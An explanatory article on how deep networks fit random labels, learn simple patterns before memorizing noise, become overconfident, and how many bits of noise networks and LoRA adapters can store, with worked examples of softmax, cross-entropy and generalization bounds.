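# How Deep Networks Fit Random Labels, Learn Simple Patterns First and Become Overconfident

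## How a classifier is trained, and the three findings

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the thing in it, by passing numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The program's behavior depends on its parameters, or weights, which are thousands to trillions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It repeatedly compares the network's outputs with known answers and adjusts the weights so that the outputs match the answers better. A network whose output is one of a fixed list of classes is a classifier, and the known answer for each example is its label.

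Research from 2016 and 2017 found that networks trained this way can fit random labels, learn patterns shared by many examples before they memorize noise, and end up more confident than they are accurate. All three findings concern quantities that any ordinary training run produces: error on the training images, error on new images, and the probability the network assigns to its answers.

### The image collections

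Most of the experiments use CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*. It contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. 50,000 are for training and 10,000 for testing, with 1,000 test images per class. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in the same format, but divides them into 100 classes. This leaves 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as in CIFAR-10, and makes the task much harder.

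MNIST is older and easier than CIFAR-10. It consists of greyscale images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels each and ten classes. ImageNet is harder than both. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) report 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images in 1,000 classes, and they feed each image to the network at 299 by 299 pixels. Random guessing, the baseline for the error rates below, gives 90% error on CIFAR-10 and 99.9% on ImageNet.

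### One image through the network

A CIFAR-10 photograph enters the network as 3,072 numbers: a red, green and blue value for each of its 1,024 pixels. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the results to the next layer. The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Logits can be negative and need not add up to any particular total. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

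To turn logits into probabilities, the network applies the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the sum over all classes:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

where zⱼ is the logit of class j and pⱼ its probability. A worked example in Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression*, a chapter of an online textbook, has just three classes, cat, chicken and dog, with logits 1.0, 2.2 and 0.3. The exponentials are about 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10. The predicted class is chicken. The probability that goes with it, 0.69, is the network's confidence.

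The probabilities depend only on the differences between the logits, so adding 5 to all three changes nothing. A network can also become more confident without changing any of its predictions. For example, multiplying all three logits by 2 raises its confidence from 0.69 to 0.90, but their ranking stays the same, so the network still predicts "chicken".

### The loss and one step of training

Training requires a number, called the loss, that measures how bad an output was. For classifiers this is usually cross-entropy, also known as negative log-likelihood, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. If the photograph's label is chicken, the loss is −log 0.69, or about 0.37, and if the label is dog, it is −log 0.10, or about 2.30. The loss approaches zero as the probability of the correct label approaches 1, and it grows without limit as that probability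 approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce very large losses.

The derivative of this loss with respect to each logit is the predicted probability of that class, minus 1 if the class is the labelled one. With the label chicken, the derivatives are 0.21 for cat, −0.31 for chicken and 0.10 for dog. Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so the chicken logit goes up and the other two go down in proportion to their predicted probabilities. If one step could subtract these numbers from the logits directly, the confidence in chicken would rise from 0.69 to about 0.78.

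In a real network, the step changes the weights, because the logits are computed from them. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers to compute how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. Each weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss, by an amount that depends on a setting called the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) averages the derivatives over a small random batch of images for each step, instead of over the whole training set. One pass through all the training images is called an epoch. With batches of 100, an epoch on CIFAR-10 takes 500 steps.

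A full training run takes many epochs, so the network processes each photograph many times, always with the same label. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the ResNet family of very deep networks, uses a learning rate of 0.1 at the start of training on CIFAR-10 and divides it by ten after 32,000 steps and again after 48,000. Training stops at 64,000 steps.

This procedure doesn't check whether a label is correct. If someone mislabels the chicken photograph as "dog", the same arithmetic gives derivatives of 0.21, 0.69 and −0.90. The step then pushes the dog logit up harder than it pushed the chicken logit up under the correct label, because the error measured against the wrong label is larger.

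In the example, the network's answer was right before the step, but the step could still lower the cross-entropy. Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression Implementation* explains that people judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of examples where the top class matches the label, while gradient descent works on cross-entropy. Gradient descent can't use accuracy because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no answers, so the derivative of accuracy is zero almost everywhere. Cross-entropy always has a slope, so gradient descent can keep lowering it by making the logits larger even after the classification is correct.

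Minimizing cross-entropy can make a network overconfident because a training set usually holds only one label per photograph, and the loss for that label is lowest at a probability of 1. Suppose a blurry photograph has a 60% chance of showing a shirt and a 40% chance of showing a T-shirt. If its label were drawn many times, the average loss would be lowest when the network reported exactly 0.6 and 0.4.

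### Training error, test error and what lies between them

Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among examples from the same source that were not used in training. The generalization gap is test error minus training error, so it equals the test error when training error is zero. Zhang and colleagues trained a small version of Inception, a Google image network, on the true CIFAR-10 labels. It ended with a training error of 0% and a test error of 14.25%, so its gap was 14.25 percentage points.

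Test error is an estimate. With 10,000 test images, the random choice of images alone moves an error rate of 14% by about a third of a point in either direction, so small differences between networks mean little. The estimate also stays unbiased only as long as nobody uses the test images to make decisions about the network. Researchers set aside a third group of images, the validation set, for those decisions. On CIFAR-10 they often take 5,000 of the 50,000 training images for it.

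A network is overparameterized if it has more parameters than training examples. The 110-layer ResNet has 1.7 million parameters for CIFAR-10, or 34 for every training image. This comparison is crude because the network has to get ten outputs right for each image, one per class. *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) estimates how many parameters an exact fit needs by multiplying the number of examples by the number of classes. By this estimate, CIFAR-10 needs 500,000 parameters, less than a third of what the ResNet has, and ImageNet needs about a billion, more than many ImageNet networks have.

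Interpolation means fitting every training label exactly, including the wrong ones. The word comes from curve fitting, where a curve interpolates a set of points if it passes through all of them.

Label noise is a share of wrong labels in an otherwise correct training set. Real datasets contain some by accident, but experimenters usually add it on purpose so that they know which labels are wrong. Zhang and colleagues replace each label, with a chosen probability, with a class drawn at random from the full list. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so about one replacement in ten is correct by chance, and replacing half the labels makes about 45% of all labels wrong. Replacing every label produces random labels, which nothing in the images predicts. A network that fits such a label must have memorized it, meaning that it could not have worked out the label from a pattern shared with other examples.

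### What researchers expected around 2016

The textbook view was that a model with more parameters than examples would overfit unless something restrained it. It would fit accidents of the training set and do badly on new data. The standard illustration is a polynomial with as many coefficients as there are data points, which can pass through every point, however scattered, but will often swing wildly in between. On this view, test error follows a U-shaped curve as model size increases, because models that are too small miss the real pattern and models that are too large pick up false ones. Belkin and colleagues cite a well-known statistics textbook for the corollary that a model with zero training error has overfit and will typically generalize poorly, a view they considered still widely accepted when they wrote.

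The restraints are called regularization. Weight decay penalizes large weights. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, and data augmentation adds cropped or otherwise altered copies of the images. Early stopping ends training before the training loss reaches its minimum.

Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* sets out a sound argument behind the expectation. If a model could have fitted any labels, then fitting these ones is no evidence that it has found a pattern. The textbook compares this to Karl Popper's point that a theory compatible with every possible observation gives us no information about the world. But the argument shows only that we can't conclude from low training error alone that test error will be low, not that test error will be high. The older view treated these two claims as the same, which did little harm for polynomials and many other classical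 models.

By 2015, practitioners were already getting excellent results from deep networks with far more parameters than training examples. The 110-layer ResNet, for example, reached a test error of 6.43% on CIFAR-10. One possible explanation was that these networks could not really use all their parameters, because gradient descent, regularization or the network's structure kept them away from bad solutions. Nobody had tested this explanation very directly.

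### The three findings

In November 2016, Zhang and colleagues reported that standard image networks can fit randomly drawn training labels with zero or near-zero training error. The same kinds of network generalize well when trained on the true labels, so being able to memorize a whole training set does not by itself stop a network from generalizing.

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, June 2017) reported that networks learn simple patterns, shared by many examples, before they memorize noise. When some training labels are random, accuracy on held-out images with correct labels peaks before the network has fitted its training set, and then falls.

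Also in June 2017, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that modern networks are overconfident, meaning that their average confidence is higher than their accuracy. Dividing all the logits by a single number, chosen on held-out data, removes most of the mismatch on most datasets without changing any predicted class.

Both 2017 papers build on the 2016 paper by Zhang and colleagues. Arpit and colleagues also train on random labels and random inputs, but they dispute part of the earlier paper's interpretation. They argue that a network's ability to memorize noise does not mean it treats real data the same way, and that how much it memorizes depends on the data as well as on the network. Guo and colleagues take up the puzzle of why large networks generalize with little regularization, without using random labels. They suggest as a partial answer that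 these networks do overfit, but in their probabilities and not in their error rate.

All three findings come from image classifiers, though Guo and colleagues also tested networks that sort news articles and film reviews. The networks were tiny by current standards. The CIFAR-10 models of Zhang and colleagues had between 1.2 and 1.8 million parameters. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (July 2026) describes a language model with 2.8 trillion parameters, over a million times as many, with 104 billion active at a time. A language model is still a kind of classifier, since it uses a softmax to choose the next piece of text from a fixed vocabulary (160,000 entries for Kimi K3) and is usually trained with cross-entropy loss. This gives some reason to expect the findings to carry over, but the data, the length of training and the later stages of training all differ, so only evidence from newer networks can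 show how far each finding holds today.

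## The random-label test and what it rules out

Zhang and colleagues took their method from statistics, where a randomization test destroys a relationship in the data to see which results still hold. They trained each network on the ordinary training set, then drew a random class for every image and trained a fresh copy of the network on those labels. They kept the images, the network, the optimizer and its settings the same. Each image also kept its random label throughout training, so a picture of a frog might be labeled "truck" in every epoch.

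With random labels, test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was bound to end near 10%, the level of guessing. The networks still fitted the random training labels with little extra difficulty, which surprised Zhang and colleagues, who had expected training to fail or slow down a lot.

The runs on true and random labels use the same architecture, number of weights and optimizer, but only the run on true labels has a small generalization gap. The network trained on random labels fits its training set and does no better than guessing on test data. The shared properties therefore can't explain the small gap unless the explanation also refers to the data.

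### The results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Zhang and colleagues tested four main networks on CIFAR-10. The small Inception and the small AlexNet are convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image. The other two are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks with one or three layers of 512 units between input and output. The table gives accuracies in percent. Only the runs in the last column used regularizers.

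| Network | Weights | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels | Training, random labels, with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100 | 9.78 | 100 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 | failed to converge |
| MLP, three layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100 | 10.48 | 100 |
| MLP, one layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 | 99.21 |

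The small Inception reaches 100% training accuracy with either set of labels, while its generalization gap grows from about 14 points to about 90.

Trained on ImageNet without regularizers, the full-size Inception v3 fitted 95.20% of the random labels and had a test accuracy of 0.11%. With the true labels, it reached 99.53% training accuracy and 59.80% test accuracy. Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted any settings for the random labels, and they thought some tuning could probably bring the fit to 100%.

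Random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor. The loss took longer to start falling because the labels initially had nothing to do with the network's outputs, but it then fell quickly.

### Partly random labels and scrambled images

In further runs, Zhang and colleagues randomized only a share of the labels. The networks fitted every training label at every noise level, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels until it reached 90%. The rise was gradual because the networks learned from the remaining correct labels while memorizing the wrong ones.

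They also altered the images in three ways. For "shuffled pixels", they rearranged the pixels of every image, in both the training and test sets, using the same random permutation. This keeps all the information about the class but separates neighboring pixels. For "random pixels", they used a different permutation for each image, which preserves its overall colors but none of its shapes. For "Gaussian", they replaced the images with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the dataset. The networks could fit all three. The filters of a convolutional network suit photographs, where nearby pixels are related, but this built-in structure evidently doesn't prevent the network from memorizing noise.

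The small Inception began to fit random pixels and Gaussian noise sooner than random labels on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest this might be because noise images are further apart from each other. Two photographs of ships resemble each other, so if one is randomly labeled "cat" and the other "truck", the network has to separate inputs that it would otherwise treat alike. Noise images don't form groups of similar images, so the network can fit arbitrary labels to them more easily.

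Whether a network fits noise images faster than random labels depends on the training settings. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, repeated the comparison on CIFAR-10 with a small convolutional network. With batches of 108 images and a learning rate of 0.01, the curves they fitted to their runs imply that the full training set takes about 12 epochs to reach 95% training accuracy with true labels, 31 with noise images and 36 with random labels. With batches of 1,728 and a learning rate of 0.16, the network still fitted the random labels but did not completely fit the noise images within 100 epochs. They ran each setting only once and saw some unstable training on noise images, so the exact numbers may not be reliable. Still, noise images are clearly not always easier to fit than random labels, so the distance between inputs can't be the whole explanation.

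### What regularizers change

On the older view, regularization should have prevented this. *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas* (Martin and Mahoney, 2017) gives the example of a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, with 90% training accuracy. If someone randomizes a tenth of the labels and retrains the classifier, it may overfit and reach 90% again. According to the textbooks, tuning the regularization can always avoid this, and training and test accuracy should then both be at most about 80%.

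Weight decay at its default strength made almost no difference to how well the small Inception and the MLPs fitted random labels. On ImageNet it lowered training accuracy on random labels from 95.20% to 87.81%, or to 91.18% when dropout was added. Data augmentation makes the task harder because the network sees a newly altered copy of each image in every epoch. The small Inception still fitted 99.93% of the random labels with random cropping, and 99.28% with random flips and rotations. For these augmented runs, Zhang and colleagues trained for longer and raised what they call the weight decay factor from 0.95 to 0.999, though this appears to be the factor by which the learning rate is multiplied each epoch.

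Regularizers did help on true labels. Inception v3 reached 77.84% test accuracy on ImageNet with data augmentation, dropout and weight decay together, and 59.80% with none of them. Augmentation alone accounted for 13 of the 18 points gained. But even the accuracy without regularizers was far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularization can improve generalization but is neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for it.

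The small AlexNet is the exception. It fitted 99.82% of the random labels without weight decay but failed to converge with it, and Zhang and colleagues don't explain why. Martin and Mahoney also mention in passing, without details, that they found reproducing the random-label result "not so easy". Later groups have trained networks on random labels many times, so the result is not in doubt. But the original claim was that networks "easily fit random labels", and how easily they do so depends on the architecture and the settings.

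### A small network that fits any labels

Zhang and colleagues also prove that fitting arbitrary labels takes surprisingly few weights. For any n distinct inputs of d numbers each, and any n labels, there is a two-layer network with 2n + d weights that outputs exactly those labels. Its units are ReLUs (rectified linear units), which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The network computes

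c(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ max(a·x − bⱼ, 0)

where the sum runs over n units. All units share the d weights in a, and each has its own threshold bⱼ and output weight wⱼ, which makes 2n + d in total.

The proof constructs the weights in three steps.

1. Choose a so that the products a·x are different for all n inputs. This is always possible. Two distinct inputs give the same product only if a is exactly perpendicular to the difference between them, and a finite number of pairs can't rule out every direction. In practice a random direction will do.
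2. Number the inputs in increasing order of their products t₁ < t₂ < … < tₙ, and place one threshold just before each, so that b₁ < t₁ < b₂ < t₂ < … < bₙ < tₙ.
3. Solve for the output weights one at a time. Unit j outputs zero for every input before the j-th, so the network's output for input i depends only on w₁ to wᵢ. The weight wᵢ is multiplied by tᵢ − bᵢ, which is positive, so there is always exactly one value of wᵢ that makes the output equal to the label.

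For example, take three inputs with products 1, 2 and 3, thresholds 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, and labels 1, 0 and 1. The equations are:

- 0.5w₁ = 1, so w₁ = 2.
- 1.5w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 0, so w₂ = −6.
- 2.5w₁ + 1.5w₂ + 0.5w₃ = 1, so w₃ = 10.

If the middle label were 1 instead of 0, the same procedure would give weights of 2, −4 and 4. In the original example, the weights grow quickly and the function swings between the points it fits. It rises to 2 at a product of 1.5 and falls to −2 at 2.5, although all the labels are 0 or 1.

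For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, the formula gives 103,072 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception. A network with that many weights can output the right class number for every training image under any labeling. A network with ten outputs, one per class, could use the same vector a and the same thresholds for every output. It would need 553,072 weights, close to the 500,000 that Belkin and colleagues' rule of thumb gives.

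The construction needs a very wide layer, with one unit for each of the n examples. Zhang and colleagues show that a network with k layers can do the same with a width of order n/k. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, not that gradient descent would find them. The evidence that it does comes from the experiments. How many bits of noise a trained network can store is a separate question.

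### Rademacher complexity

A goal of statistical learning theory is to guarantee in advance that the generalization gap will be small. One way to do this is to measure how flexible a set of classifiers is. *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) proved general bounds based on how well the set can fit random noise, which is very close to what the random-label test measures.

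Take a problem with two classes, coded as +1 and −1, and let H be the set of all classifiers that a network can become with any choice of weights. Give each training input xᵢ a random sign σᵢ, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For a classifier h, the average of σᵢh(xᵢ) is 1 if h matches every sign and 0 if it matches half of them. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the best average that any classifier in H can achieve, averaged over all drawings of the signs:

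R(H) = E_σ [ sup_h (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢh(xᵢ) ]

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, quote the bound that follows from it. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set, every classifier in H satisfies

test error ≤ training error + R(H) + 3√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.018. If the best classifier in H could match only 55% of random signs on average, R(H) would be 0.1, and the bound would give a useful guarantee that any classifier with zero training error has a test error of at most about 12%.

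If the network can match all the random signs, R(H) is 1 and the bound limits the test error to 1.018. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound is true but gives no information. Theorists call such a bound vacuous.

The experiments used ten classes rather than two, though Zhang and colleagues expect the same result for two. Gradient descent may also miss the best-fitting classifier in H, but this strengthens the argument, because that classifier would fit the labels at least as well as the one gradient descent finds.

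### VC dimension

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is an older and cruder measure. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that H can label in every possible way with two classes. The resulting bound on the generalization gap is the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of examples, up to constant and logarithmic factors.

The two-layer theorem shows why this fails. A network with 2n + d weights can produce all 2ⁿ labelings of any n distinct inputs, so its VC dimension is at least n, and the bound on the gap is around 1 or higher. For ReLU networks with W weights and L layers, *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) puts the VC dimension between constant multiples of WL log(W/L) and WL log W, so it grows faster than the number of weights. Zhao (2026), in the deep learning theory monograph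 *From Approximation to Emergence*, explains that a VC bound is useful only if there are at least about as many examples as weights. The small Inception does not meet this condition, since it has 33 weights per training image.

VC bounds were already useless for overparameterized networks before 2016. As Zhao notes, the random-label test ruled out the remaining hope that training with SGD on natural images would keep such networks from using their full capacity.

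### Uniform stability

Stability bounds are based instead on how much the result of training depends on any single example. Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002) derived generalization bounds from this idea in *Stability and Generalization*. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015) applied it to SGD in *Train faster, generalize better*, and Hardt and Recht later worked on the random-label paper.

A training algorithm is ε-uniformly stable if replacing any one example in any training set changes the expected loss on every input by at most ε. The expectation is over the algorithm's own randomness, such as the order of the examples.

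If an algorithm is ε-uniformly stable, its expected generalization gap is at most ε. Suppose we replace one training example with a fresh example from the same source. Because both examples come from the same source, the expected training loss equals the expected loss on the fresh example when the network trains on the new set. The expected test loss is the expected loss on that same example when the network trains on the original set. The two sets differ in only one example, so by stability the two expected losses differ by at most ε.

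If the loss is the error rate, the expected gap on random labels is about 0.9, so ε must be at least 0.9. The definition covers all training sets, whatever their labels, so the same ε applies to the true labels. It guarantees only that the gap there is no larger than ε, and the actual gap is 0.14.

Hardt and colleagues had concluded that any model trained by SGD in a reasonable amount of time generalizes well. For networks, their theorem requires small steps, and the number of steps can grow only slightly faster than the number of examples. Zhang and colleagues point out that this allows very few passes through the data. Networks that fit random labels train for longer than this, so they don't contradict the theorem. But their training takes only a small multiple of the usual time, so short training can't explain why some networks generalize and others don't.

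### What the test does not rule out

As Arpit and colleagues argue, the test doesn't show that a network trained on true labels memorizes them. It also doesn't show that a model able to fit any labels must generalize badly. Zhang and colleagues note that the puzzle of why such models can generalize well also arises with linear models.

The test rules out only bounds that take the same value for true and random labels. A bound can avoid this by depending on the labels or on the particular solution that training finds. Zhao lists several quantities such a bound could use, including the size of the weights and the margin by which the correct class outscores the others. Another option is a weaker kind of stability, which averages over training sets from the actual source instead of taking the worst case. Zhao proves that it equals the expected generalization gap, so it would separate true from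 random labels, but it is difficult to calculate without measuring the gap itself.

Uniform convergence, the technique behind the VC and Rademacher bounds, limits the gap between training and test error for all classifiers in a set at once. The random-label test shows that this fails for the set of everything the network can compute. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, show that it can fail even when the set is shrunk to the classifiers that gradient descent actually picks. In their examples, which include a linear classifier and a wide ReLU network, every classifier in the shrunken set has a tiny test error, yet the best possible bound of this type is still close to 1. Their results leave open whether uniform convergence could work for networks trained with weight decay or another explicit regularizer.

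Becker and colleagues turned the test into a measurement that works during ordinary training. They trained networks on true labels and attached an extra output layer, which learned to predict a random label for each image from the network's last internal layer. Training the extra layer did not affect the rest of the network. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, the extra layer picked the correct random label out of 100,000 for about 70% of the images. It failed when the rest of the network was untrained, so the information about individual images must have come from the training on true labels. Becker and colleagues treat this accuracy as an estimate of Rademacher complexity, and common regularizers lower it. The estimate is rough because the accuracy also depends on the size of the extra layer.

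They then trained the networks to make the extra layer fail. Its accuracy fell to chance in both of their main experiments. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 points on ImageNet, to 68.5%, but fell on CIFAR-100. A network that fits random labels less well therefore does not always generalize better.

### What a network learns from random labels

Attri and Guth trained 20 networks on the same random labels, each with different initial weights. The networks ended up agreeing almost perfectly on the training images. On the test images, they disagreed more and more as training went on, while each became more confident. This counts against the idea that memorizing networks all measure similarity between images the same way and give a new image the label of the most similar training image. If they did, they would agree on new images too.

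The networks don't store each label separately either. Attri and Guth found that networks needed fewer passes over each image (epochs) when there were more randomly labeled images to fit. The fitted curve for their standard settings gives nearly 60 epochs for 3,125 images and about 36 for 50,000. The number of epochs also fell when they kept the steps per epoch roughly constant, and they don't know the cause.

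A network trained on random labels can also learn something about the images themselves. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020), Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels, then on 25,000 different images. It learned the new labels, whether true or random, faster than a network that started from scratch. Larger weights could have produced this effect, so the researchers scaled the weights back to their initial size before the second stage, and most of their networks still learned faster.

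Maennel and colleagues' explanation starts with the first layer. Small patches of photographs vary much more in some directions, such as overall brightness, than in others. These main directions of variation are called principal components. They prove that, for inputs with a Gaussian distribution, training on random labels makes the first-layer weights vary along the same principal components as the data. The proof uses symmetry. Random labels carry no information and the initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction, so only the inputs can make one direction different from another.

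To test this, they replaced the trained first-layer filters of a small network with random ones that had the same pattern of variation. This recovered almost all the gain in speed. They then computed starting weights for three layers directly from the images, without any training on random labels. After 100 steps on true labels, test accuracy was 40%, compared with 31% from an ordinary start. After 1,000 steps, it was 56% compared with 53%.

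With a different scale of initial weights and a different number of random classes, training on random labels first made VGG16 learn more slowly afterwards. Maennel and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the later layers, which had specialized to the first set of images. Many ReLUs in these layers output zero for almost all the new images, and a ReLU that outputs zero passes back no derivative, so it can't learn from that image. Making the layers wider reduced the harm. Across their experiments, training on random labels first very often sped up later training and rarely slowed it down. The advantage was mainly in speed. In the VGG16 example, final test accuracy on true labels was lower than when training from scratch, both when the random labels had sped up later training and when they had slowed it down.

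## How many bits of noise a network can store

The small Inception fitted all 50,000 random labels on CIFAR-10, so the experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives only a lower bound on how much a network can store. To find the limit, researchers count the noise in bits and add more until the network can't fit any more.

### The information in random labels

One bit is the information in a fair coin flip. A label drawn at random from V equally likely classes carries log₂ V bits, so n independent random labels carry

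K = n log₂ V

bits. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, call this quantity the dataset complexity. Since nothing in the inputs predicts the labels, no method can record them in fewer bits on average. A network that reproduces all of them must hold at least that much information in its weights.

A network may also have stored only part of the information. Without any, the best it can do is give every class a probability of 1/V, and each label then costs log₂ V bits to write down. If training has raised the probability of the i-th label to pᵢ, that label costs only −log₂ pᵢ bits. The total saving is the number of bits stored:

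M = Σᵢ (log₂ V + log₂ pᵢ)

With ten classes, a label carries 3.32 bits. A network has stored 2.32 of them if it gives the label a probability of 0.5, and all of them if it gives a probability of 1. A probability of 0.01 counts as −3.32 bits, so confident mistakes reduce the total.

The 50,000 random CIFAR-10 labels carry about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. The small Inception has 1,649,402 parameters, so it stored about 0.10 bits per parameter. If each parameter takes 32 bits, the labels are about 0.3% of the network's size.

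The 1,281,167 random ImageNet labels carry 12.8 million bits. Zhang and colleagues don't give a parameter count for Inception v3, but PyTorch's documentation page *torchvision.models.inception v3* lists 27.2 million, including an extra output branch used only in training. Hugging Face's *Model card for inception_v3.tv_in1k* lists 23.8 million without this branch. The labels therefore carry 0.47 bits per parameter with the branch or 0.54 without it. The network fitted only 95.20% of the labels, so it stored about 0.43 or 0.50 bits per parameter, assuming its errors were spread evenly over the other classes.

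The two-layer construction of Zhang and colleagues does better in theory, with 1.6 bits for each of its 103,072 weights. It also works for labels that are arbitrary real numbers, so it could hold unlimited information, but only because the theorem allows weights of unlimited precision. In a real computer, a 16-bit weight can't hold more than 16 bits.

### Adding noise until the network is full

A measurement of the limit for one kind of network appeared in the same month as the random-label paper. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied recurrent networks, which apply the same weights over several time steps. They drew random binary inputs with random yes-or-no labels and treated the number of examples, b, as one more setting to tune. If the network got a share p of the labels right, they counted

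b (1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p))

stored bits. This is b at 100% accuracy and zero at 50%. At 90% accuracy it is only 0.53b, so a network that gets a tenth of the labels wrong has stored little more than half of the information.

Each network did best on a dataset with about as many labels as the number of bits the network could store. Capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, at 3 to 6 bits per parameter, and Collins and colleagues estimated about 5. For comparison, classical theory gives at least 2 bits per parameter for a perceptron, a network with a single layer of weights. A perceptron with N inputs, N binary outputs and N² weights can fit 2N input patterns with arbitrary outputs, or 2N² bits.

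Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, made the same kind of measurement on transformers, the architecture of today's language models. They trained the models on sequences of 64 tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model predicts one at a time), with each token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and each sequence carries 704. The sequences have no grammar or meaning to learn, so if a trained model can encode one in fewer than 704 bits, its weights must store part of that sequence.

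GPT-style models trained for a million steps on small random datasets stored nearly all of the data. With larger datasets, the total number of stored bits rose until it reached a maximum. This maximum was proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 20 million parameters can thus hold about 72 million bits, or around 100,000 of the random sequences.

The models trained on random tokens had between 100,000 and 20 million parameters. The study's larger models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, were trained on real text, so applying the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter to large models is an extrapolation.

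### The capacity of LoRA adapters

Many people adapt a language model to their own data with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), in which they freeze the model's weights and train a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter adds a scaled product of two thin matrices, BA, to each weight matrix W that it adapts. The adapter's rank is the number of columns in B. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, a rank-4 adapter has 8,000 trainable parameters instead of a million. People often publish adapters trained on private data, so it matters how much of that data an adapter could contain.

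In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) trained adapters on the same kind of random sequences. The table gives the number of bits stored per trainable parameter for a base model with 2.2 million parameters, after three lengths of training. A transformer layer has an attention part, which combines information from different positions in the text, and an MLP part, which processes each position separately.

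| What is trained | Trainable parameters | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| Adapter, all matrices, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| Adapter, MLP only, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| Adapter, all matrices, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.76 | 2.99 |
| Adapter, attention only, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
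| Adapter, all matrices, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.39 |

The whole model stores close to the number of bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues found, and the adapters store fewer. An adapter on the MLP parts stores 1.5 times as much as one on the attention parts, with nearly the same number of parameters.

These figures are lower bounds, mainly because the networks were still storing more bits when training stopped. The last doubling of the training time increased the amount stored by 2 to 7%. A rank-1 adapter on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a pretrained model with about half a billion parameters, stored 2.22 bits per parameter after 16,000 steps and 2.53 after 64,000. The figures are also lower bounds because Tan and colleagues used only one optimizer and one type of schedule.

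The counting method lowers the figures further. A pretrained model is fitted to real language, so it needs more than 704 bits to encode a random sequence (1,068 on average for Qwen2.5-0.5B). The adapter first has to undo this fit, and none of that change counts as storage.

The frozen model can also make an adapter appear to store less than it does. On a base model with random weights, a rank-16 adapter seemed to hold only 0.71 bits per parameter because the logits were too small. The largest possible logit was about 3.8, with the other 2,047 near zero, so softmax could not give any token a probability above about 2%. When Tan and colleagues also trained a single multiplier for all the logits, the measurement rose to 3.23 bits per parameter.

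### Why the estimates differ

The length of training explains much of the spread. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained language models on invented biographies with randomly chosen birth dates, universities and employers. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

Measured capacity also depends on training settings. Song and Ye found 0.785 bits per parameter in small transformers trained with strong weight decay and dropout, while Collins and colleagues reached 5 after hundreds to thousands of tuning runs for each type of network.

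Morris and colleagues found that training with 32-bit rather than 16-bit precision doubled the memory but raised capacity by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li reduced the precision after training instead. Rounding the weights to 8 bits lost none of the stored facts, but rounding them to 4 bits cut the capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

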